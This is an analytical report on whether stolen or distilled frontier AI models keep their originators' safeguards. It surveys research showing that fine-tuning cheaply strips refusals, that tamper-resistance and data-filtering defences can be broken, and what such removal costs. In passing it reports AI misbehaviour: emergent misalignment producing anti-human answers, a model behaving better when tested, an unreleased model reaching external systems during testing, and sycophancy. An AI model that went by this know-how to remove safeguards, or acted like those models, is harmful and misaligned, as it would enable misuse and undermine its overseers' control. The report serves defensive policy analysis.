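# Whether Stolen AI Capability Spreads Without the Originator's Safety Practices

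## The claim and what it assumes

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Rivals copy from them. A rival might steal a model's files, learn an unpublished training method from a former employee, or send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The rival wants capability, such as better coding or scientific reasoning. The developers also work hard to make their models difficult to abuse and to keep them under control, but it isn't obvious that a rival who copies the capability also gets these protections. Below, the originator is the developer whose work is copied, and the recipient is the party that gains it.

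The best-known statement of the worry comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts and training their own models on them. In this technique, called distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. It objects to distillation without permission, and its central claim is that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards".

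Two sentences later the wording softens, and such models are described as "unlikely to retain" the safeguards. This is a different claim, because a model could retain none of Claude's safeguards and still have good ones if DeepSeek's own staff added them.

Other sources make different versions of the claim. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, bears the same date as Anthropic's post but is more careful. It says copying may replicate capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, went much further. He wrote in a memorandum that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage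 to steal US AI technology* (2026). This allegation of intent fits stolen files better than distillation, since a student model that never learned the protocols has none to strip. By October Anthropic had a third version. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that companies have "in practice" released distilled models without "proportionally robust safeguards". This version is the most useful because it describes what the recipients did, which outsiders can test.

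China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Because the two sides disagree about whether distillation is theft, "copying" is the safer word.

### How a frontier model is built, and what a rival can copy

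A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model processes enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next in a text. It learns facts, languages and programming in the process, but it does not become particularly reluctant to help with dangerous requests, such as making a nerve agent.

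In post-training, the developer refines the pretrained model. Methods include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate high-quality solutions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives it hard problems and rewards solutions that pass a check. Much of the safety training also happens in this phase. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, for instance, lists training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the company's baseline measures.

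The developer then deploys the model, usually by running it on rented or owned servers. Customers use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, but they never receive the weights. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter.

The weights are the most complete thing a rival can steal. Anthropic calls them "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability", and whoever holds them can use or retrain the model without permission. Methods are the recipes for building a model, and an unpublished method is an algorithmic secret. Someone who learns a method still has to get the chips and data and do the training.

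Distillation uses a model's outputs. American companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights, but CNAS points out that distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't require the weights. Distillers most prize the model's reasoning, the step-by-step text it produces on the way to an answer. Developers tend to hide this text, and distillers try to get it anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the model into revealing its reasoning, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. A recipient can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts, in which case the student may never see the teacher's own answers.

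### Four layers of safety practice

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists safety work by task, from writing policies to finding new kinds of misuse, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it by stage, from research to internal use to public release. A rival can copy only the protections it can reach, so this report sorts them by location, into four layers.

Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Anyone who copies the weights also copies these safeguards.

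**System-level safeguards** are protections the operator runs around the model. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one such set. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic used classifiers with its Claude Fable model to redirect to a weaker model any request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. System-level safeguards also include account checks and human investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking spy whose AI agents, running on Claude, rebuilt their malware each time a security product detected it. Anthropic cut the operation off, though only after the spy had targeted more than 20 organizations. It could not have cut off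 the spy's access to a private copy of the weights.

**Evaluations and release decisions.** Before release, developers test what a model can do and how it behaves, and may withhold it or add protections depending on the results. Some also let governments test their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to its systems at several stages of development.

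**Working habits** are what people at the company do when something looks wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes a statement that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Some of this is written procedure, and some is tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions don't convey.

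The table shows what could pass by each route in principle.

| What the rival copies | Trained behaviour | System-level safeguards | Evaluations and release decisions | Working habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, in full, though the recipient can then try to train it away | No, unless the thief takes that software too | No, though the originator's published test results still describe the model | No |
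| Methods | Only if the haul includes safety-training methods and the recipient uses them | Designs can pass; the recipient has to build and run them | Test procedures can pass; the decisions cannot | In part, if experienced staff move |
| Outputs | In part, where the outputs display it | No, though a teacher's answers could help train a classifier | No | No |

Only the trained behaviour has much chance of transferring automatically. A recipient has to build every other protection, or at least choose to use it. A weak version of the claim is therefore true almost by definition, since a rival that copies a model does not also get Anthropic's investigators. The phrase "stripped out entirely", in Anthropic's February post, is also misleading about most of the protections, because they were never part of what the rival copied.

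### The four premises

To get from there to the conclusion that copying makes the world more dangerous, one needs something like this:

1. Copying transfers real capability.
2. It leaves the safety behind.
3. The recipient does not supply safety of its own.
4. Without copying, the recipient would have got there later, or more safely.

Each of these assumptions could be false, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others. Anthropic's sentence about missing safeguards depends only on the middle two, so someone could accept it in full and still doubt that copying changed much.

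The evidence for Premise 1 is reasonably good, at least for its direction. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 model and tested them on fixing real software bugs, using SWE-bench Verified. The student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4%, while the one that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI found the same ordering on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. So the detail in the outputs is valuable for training a student. But both experiments, as described, compare one distilled student with another, so they don't measure how much a student gains from distillation overall.

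Nobody outside the accused companies can measure that gain properly. Doing so would require training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that analysts have neither the base model nor either set of data, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science and engineering benchmarks and lag on abstract puzzles, but this pattern is equally consistent with distillation of science and engineering skills and with developers focusing their limited resources on them. CNAS instead infers a benefit from the companies' behaviour, since skilled firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble for nothing. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. The Kratsios memorandum, as quoted by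 Asia Times, says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. If so, they are also less dangerous than their scores suggest.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how the capability is taken. For stolen weights, it is false at the time of the theft, because the weights retain the model's training to refuse. The argument must then be that a recipient can easily remove that training. Premise 2 is more plausible for distillation, because the student model starts from its own weights and learns from the teacher's outputs. If the recipient asks the teacher only about code, those outputs will contain few refusals to imitate. The Frontier Model Forum says that models distilled for coding have learned "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training, but it offers no experiment to support this.

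*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) examines whether American models that learn from Chinese ones pick up Chinese censorship. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The student got better at financial reasoning and showed no similar censorship. The study was meant to reassure American buyers, and it comes from CTGT, a company that promotes its own finance models in the same article. Still, political censorship and weapons refusals are both restraints that developers train into a model, so if censorship doesn't transfer with lessons in finance, one shouldn't count on weapons refusals transferring with lessons in coding.

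Premise 3 probably needs the most argument but gets the least. The recipients in the distillation cases are companies with their own engineers and post-training, and nothing about distilling from Claude prevents them from teaching the student model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's February post moves from "unlikely to retain" to "lack" without addressing this possibility. The October version at least asserts that the recipients fell short. The premise holds for structural reasons in one case. If the recipient publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and the recipient cannot supply those safeguards even if it wants to.

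Premise 4 is about what would have happened without copying. In a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it significantly shortens their development and cuts its cost. This supports the claim that the companies would otherwise have reached the same capability later, but not that they would have done so more safely. Suppose a company would have got there on its own eight months later, with equally weak safeguards. Copying then brought the capability eight months sooner, which may matter a lot, but it didn't reduce the amount of safety training. A copy could even be safer, if stolen weights come with better refusals than the thief would have trained. On the other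 hand, copying can help a capability spread further. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can freely distill it from that developer's models.

### Misuse and misalignment

Two things could go wrong with a copied model. The first is misuse, where someone uses the model to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company, and it does what they ask. The second is misalignment, where the model acts against the intentions of the people running it. In the extreme case, they lose control of it. OpenAI lists the two separately among the risks it guards against.

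The harms in Anthropic's February post are all forms of misuse: bioweapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, and mass surveillance. Not all of them depend on missing safeguards. Refusals and classifiers stop outsiders from abusing a model, but they do little to stop a government that controls the model or its developer, because the government can have them switched off. Anthropic's warning that foreign labs will feed copied capabilities into military and intelligence systems therefore hardly depends on the second and third premises. That warning is about capability, and it would hold even if the student model had inherited all of Claude's refusals. The safeguards themselves matter when a terrorist or criminal has downloaded the model.

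The layers that matter most for misalignment are further down the list. A developer guards against a misaligned model by testing it, monitoring it during training, keeping it in isolated systems and being willing to stop. The table gives little reason to expect any of these practices to reach a recipient through weights or outputs. A student model might also pick up some of its teacher's dispositions, good or bad, without anyone intending it.

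The evidence is also lopsided, because outsiders have mostly tested the accused companies' models for misuse, which is fairly easy to measure. Testers send a model several hundred harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. The share that succeed is the attack success rate, and lower is safer. Misalignment has no such simple count, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. A high attack success rate means that the model will help a criminal who asks, but one can infer very little from that number alone about whether the model would deceive or disobey the company that runs it.

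## What stolen weights carry and how easily their safety training is removed

A newly stolen copy of a model writes code as well as the original and refuses the same requests, but it lacks the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that run on the originator's servers.

Nearly all the evidence about what can happen after weights are stolen comes from open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model is in much the same position as a thief. For example, for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of this Chinese open-weight model and ran them on its own cloud servers. It tested the model without system-level safeguards, to match what a private host would have. CAISI warns that such a host can also get around the model's own refusals, however well they resist clever prompts.

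Shipping safeguards with the weights doesn't help much, because whoever runs the model can trivially switch off a filter published alongside it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The originator also loses the ability to correct mistakes. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

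### When a thief would keep the alignment

Still, the trained behaviour is worth something. Originators put a lot of work into making their models truthful, willing to follow instructions and unwilling to help with a massacre, and a thief who runs the model unchanged gets the benefit of that work. Most people should prefer that a rival run a stolen Claude rather than a home-made model of equal ability with weaker refusals.

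Some thieves would leave a stolen model's safety training in place. A company that wants a coding assistant would rarely ask for anything the model refuses, and it benefits from a model that reports honestly whether the code works. Removing the training would take effort and might damage the model. An intelligence service that wants malware, or a terrorist group that wants a pathogen, would run into refusals almost at once and so have a reason to remove the training. Safety training is therefore most likely to survive theft when the thieves are the ones least likely to do harm with the model.

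The safety training in stolen weights also covers less than it seems to, because part of what developers mean by alignment is that the model follows its operator's instructions, within limits, and the thief is now the operator. The model's only input is the text it receives, so it cannot reliably detect that it is running on a thief's servers.

A company that steals a model will usually want to train it further, on its own products or in its own language, and even innocent training can weaken the model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) tested ways of preventing this by removing the training examples most likely to weaken safety. In one case, a Llama 3 model's attack success rate rose from 12.75% to 60% after training on ordinary instructions, even with the riskiest fifth removed. Results varied a lot between models, but a thief that doesn't routinely test for safety could lose most of the refusals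 it inherited without noticing.

### Why refusals come off so cheaply

Safety training comes after pre-training, so it mostly teaches a model when to withhold what it already knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place. A small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can therefore make the model stop withholding its knowledge.

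Researchers have known since at least 2023 that safety training is easy to remove. That year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and without access to the weights (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did have the weights of the largest Llama 2 chat model. For under $200, on one chip, they fine-tuned it to refuse only about 1% of harmful requests (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

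Those models are obsolete, but developers have mostly not found a way since then to make refusals hard to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer. They excluded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This matters because a badly damaged model may agree to everything and still be useless to a criminal. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90.

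Those models are small, but safety training doesn't seem any harder to remove from larger ones. In a preliminary test with only 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen3 model.

Removing safety training without damaging the model takes some care. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much capability the model could lose and only maximized harmfulness, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. They found good settings with an automated search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. A thief able to steal frontier weights can presumably manage this, and people with far fewer resources already do. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of published text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

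### The cost of removal against the cost of training

The best figures for comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of training come from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In their heaviest attack, they fine-tuned a finished model on 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50, for ten hours on a high-end chip. At the same price per token, training the model from scratch would cost about $90,000.

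That attack targeted a much tougher protection than refusals, the absence of the dangerous knowledge itself. Casper and colleagues find that even the best defences added after pre-training fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside testers attack them. Three hundred steps of the size O'Brien and colleagues used would take 10 million tokens and cost less than $2. At that price, training costs about 56,000 times as much as removing the defences. An attacker who needed 40 attempts to find good settings would still spend less than $80.

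Both sums are far larger for a frontier model, but removing the refusals probably costs a smaller fraction of what training cost. Each step of training or fine-tuning costs more on a bigger model. The originator has also trained for longer, on trillions of tokens, while nothing suggests that the attacker needs proportionally more data to undo the refusals. None of these sums includes staff or the work of collecting suitable examples, which might be the main expense for a small group.

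Removing refusals does not make a model any more capable. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make them as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity through fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained gpt-oss with web browsing for biology and with hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for both risks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that this held even with the company's own training software, which it calls "field-leading".

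That was a reasonable argument for publishing gpt-oss, but it doesn't apply to stolen weights, because a thief would target the originator's best model. If that model is already above the threshold, the thief only has to remove its safety training and doesn't need to make it more capable.

### Whether honesty goes with the refusals

A thief might want to remove a model's refusals and keep everything else. A spy agency, for instance, would like a model that writes malware on request and is honest about whether the malware works. Can the refusals be removed without making the model less honest?

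*TamperBench* shows that a model can lose its refusals while keeping nearly all of its knowledge. It measured compliance and general ability, but not whether a tampered model deceives the person running it.

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws into a user's program without mentioning them. The training data contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet on a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, for example that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something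 more general, roughly that it was the sort of assistant that harms its users.

For comparison, the same researchers fine-tuned another copy to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more readily than the insecure-code model did, but it rarely gave malicious answers to the open-ended questions. This suggests that refusals and goodwill towards the user are at least partly separate, and that a thief can remove the refusals and keep much of the goodwill. The choice of training data also appears to matter a great deal, since a thief who trains a stolen model on fraud, sabotage or covert attacks may end up with a model that is also hostile to the thief.

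Removing a model's refusals normally creates a misuse problem, but careless removal could also cause misalignment in a model held by an organization that took the weights but none of the originator's tests for deception. It is hard to say how likely this is for a frontier model, because the experiment used a short list of questions and most answers were still normal.

### Training a model to resist tampering

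If an originator could make safety training survive fine-tuning, stolen weights would be much less useful to the most dangerous thieves. Several groups have tried. One well-known method, TAR, repeatedly simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses after each one. Other methods try to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful material or make the model unlearn it.

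Published claims for these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The figure of several hundred steps mentioned above comes from independent testing. The results differ because inventors test against the attacks they had in mind, while a real attacker tries other settings until something works.

Hossain and colleagues ran their full set of attacks against seven such defences. Four of them left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models tested. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the models still complied with harmful requests. TAR did a little better. The version its inventors released lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model, a loss no company would accept in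 a flagship model.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success on models defended by TAR and a similar method from under 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget specific knowledge, by applying them to a Llama 3 model's knowledge related to biological weapons. Some slowed relearning under gentle training settings, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of settings.

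These defences may be more useful against accidental damage to safety training. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. When they tuned one defence against it, a Qwen model's post-attack harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. This attack is closer to what happens when a recipient retrains a stolen model for ordinary purposes and is happy for it to keep refusing harmful requests. Tamper resistance this strong could help such a recipient preserve the model's safety training, but it won't stop one determined to remove it.

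### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A different approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. If it never learned how to enhance a virus, removing its refusals won't enable it to explain how.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues listed technical terms from papers on hazardous biology and searched the pre-training data for documents containing at least two of them. The stricter version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. The gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

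The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored no better than chance on questions about weapons-relevant biology when they were not given answer choices. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore this knowledge, though it quickly undid a leading post-training defence. The filtered models also resisted deliberate fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences.

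Several later projects have tried to improve on filtering whole documents out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the unwanted subject but confined that knowledge to a set part of the weights, which they then deleted. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at the removed subject. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, filtered viruses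 out of the training data for protein models.

| Study | Largest model tested, in weights | Subject removed | Needed to restore it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | 305 million tokens, possibly more | Less than a tenth of that for post-training defences |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens | 13 million after unlearning; 85 to 92 million after filtering |
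| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning | |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of chip time | |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 0.10 million after filtering alone |

The rows are hard to compare because the studies used different models and definitions of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, say their models resisted up to 305 million tokens, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that many as enough for full recovery. But as research, this is real progress, because within each row the newer method matches or beats the older one, and in several of the studies its advantage grows with model size.

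The barriers remain tiny in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi's result is twenty times better than filtering alone, but the attacker still needs only about one 10,000th as much data as the model saw in training. The most expensive recovery Maiwald and colleagues measured cost less than $80. These figures assume that the attacker has the right data to train on, which is reasonable for a state but much less so for a lone terrorist. Filtering probably does more to stop people who can't collect a specialist dataset than people who can't afford the computing.

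Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, doubt that the *Deep Ignorance* models resist fine-tuning even this well. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, so that it gave the same answers as before, and then trained it on questions about hazardous biology. Within 293 steps it got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the rewriting. They conclude that the apparent resistance is an artifact of how the weights are written. That goes a bit too far, because on questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Some of the gap may therefore be real, although three runs per model are too few to be sure. Still, the rewriting requires very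 few resources, so defenders will now have to test against it.

Filtering has other known failures. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, and a thief could supply such passages by connecting a stolen model to a library or a search engine. A second defence helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Casper and colleagues note that one implementation of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers can leave virology out of the training data, but they can't make a model unwilling to help a fraudster by removing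 a particular set of documents. Filtering out hacking knowledge poses a different problem, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

Filtering protects against theft only if the originator has applied it to the stolen model, and frontier developers have a reason not to, because some of their customers want help with biology and computer security. Anthropic would have little reason to redirect such requests away from Claude Fable if the model lacked knowledge of these subjects, so the knowledge is presumably in the weights and the protection is outside them. A developer could confine a subject to removable weights, as Shilov and colleagues do, and keep a complete version for trusted customers and a reduced one for everybody else. But both versions would be on the company's servers, and a thief would take the complete one.

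### What it takes to run the weights

To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold them, software to run them and people who understand both.

A model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common high-end AI chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so a thief needs at least eight of them to run the model, and more to handle long documents or many requests at once. A company or government agency can rent that many without attracting much notice. Most criminals would find it harder, though not impossible. Serving millions of customers takes a large fleet of chips, so a chip shortage limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model more than whether the thief can use it at all.

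CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 gives an idea of what else is needed to run a model, even one whose developer wants other people to run it. CAISI rented H200s and two newer kinds of chip, chose the compressed version that the developer itself appeared to use, and followed the developer's recommended settings for half a dozen options. To check its setup, it repeated two of the developer's published tests and confirmed that the scores matched. Maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer.

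The developer of a closed model publishes no such instructions. The weights may have an unusual internal layout that no public software supports, and the best settings for running the model are in the developer's code and its engineers' memory. A thief who takes only the weights has to reconstruct all this. That would probably take a rival AI company weeks of skilled work, since its staff already do the same for their own models and can check their results against the developer's published benchmark scores. A criminal gang might never get the model working properly. The thieves best able to run stolen weights are therefore also the ones who can most easily remove the safety training.

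## What passes from teacher to student in distillation

Stolen weights come with the originator's refusals, but a student model starts with only the safety training its own developer has given it. Training on the teacher's text might pass on the teacher's safe behaviour. It might also damage the safe behaviour the student already had, and this effect is better documented.

### How distillation works

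The recipient begins by collecting prompts, usually in the areas where it wants the student to improve. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it. Then it filters out answers that are garbled, repetitive or wrong. For code and mathematics, a program can do much of this filtering by running the code or checking the result. Finally, the recipient trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. It can adjust all of the student's weights or, with less computation, train only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Most of the experiments below use LoRA.

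In its simplest form, the training makes the teacher's text more probable. Let yₜ be the token the teacher wrote at position t, cₜ everything that came before it (the prompt and the answer so far), and q the probability the student gives to a token. Training then reduces this quantity, the loss:

Loss from text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

A token the student already expected adds little to the loss, and a token that surprised it adds a lot.

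The other form uses more of the teacher. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and v runs over the vocabulary, the recipient can train the student to match the whole list:

Loss from probabilities = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log [p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ)]

The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two lists are identical.

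The two losses, averaged over everything the teacher might write, differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so they have the same target. But the student learns much more from each answer when it comes with the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher is asked how to pick a lock and is 60% likely to start refusing and 40% likely to start helping. A single saved answer shows only one of these, while the probabilities show both. A recipient with only the text would need many answers to the same prompt to estimate the 60/40 split.

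An outsider usually has only the teacher's text. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the probabilities from OpenAI's o1-mini, but the company's service did not expose them. Even if a recipient gets some probabilities, two companies' models usually divide text into different tokens, so their lists of probabilities don't line up.

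In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position in the student's text. This lets the teacher correct mistakes the student actually makes. Getting the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't write is easy for a company distilling its own model and hard for anyone else.

### Why coding data contains almost no refusals

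Both losses add up only over the prompts in the dataset. The effect of this is easiest to see with some invented numbers.

A recipient sends a teacher model 100,000 coding prompts, and the teacher refuses the ten that ask for something like ransomware. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long and a refusal is 50, refusals make up 500 of about 100 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the student's training data. The recipient then keeps only the code that passes its tests, which removes all ten refusals because they contain no code.

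Suppose the recipient had instead replaced 5,000 of the coding prompts with harmful requests and kept the refusals. The refusals would make up 5% of the examples, but still only about 0.26% of the tokens. The teacher is equally safe in both cases, since only the prompts and the filter have changed.

Two students that write identical code have the same loss on the filtered coding dataset, even if one would refuse to write ransomware and the other would comply, so the training objective doesn't favour the safer one. This is the reasoning behind the Frontier Model Forum's statement that models distilled for coding learn little of the teacher's safety training, and it seems right for refusals.

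Distillation may still pass on good behaviour other than refusals. A coding answer can show a model admitting that a test failed, or asking before it deletes a directory. A student trained on thousands of such answers could plausibly learn to be honest about its work and somewhat careful with other people's files, even if it never saw a refusal.

A developer can leave out safety training whether it distills a rival's model or its own. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). It then made smaller models by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, and it documented no safety-specific training for them. DeepSeek owned R1 and could have repeated the safety training on the smaller models.

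### What harmless data does to existing refusals

Harmless training data can weaken a student model's refusals, just as it can weaken a stolen model's. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a medical LLM lost its safety alignment when trained only on a teacher's harmless answers, with no refusals.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in more detail. They took three small models already trained to refuse harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using a standard set of 15,000 everyday instructions. The students learned partly from reference answers and partly from the teachers' token probabilities, so they had richer information than an outsider would.

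The researchers also varied the prompt template. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. They trained half of the students with these markers and half on plain text. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

| Student | Format of the test | Before distillation | Distilled with chat markers | Distilled on plain text |
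|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat markers | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plain text | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat markers | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Plain text | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Chat markers | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Plain text | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

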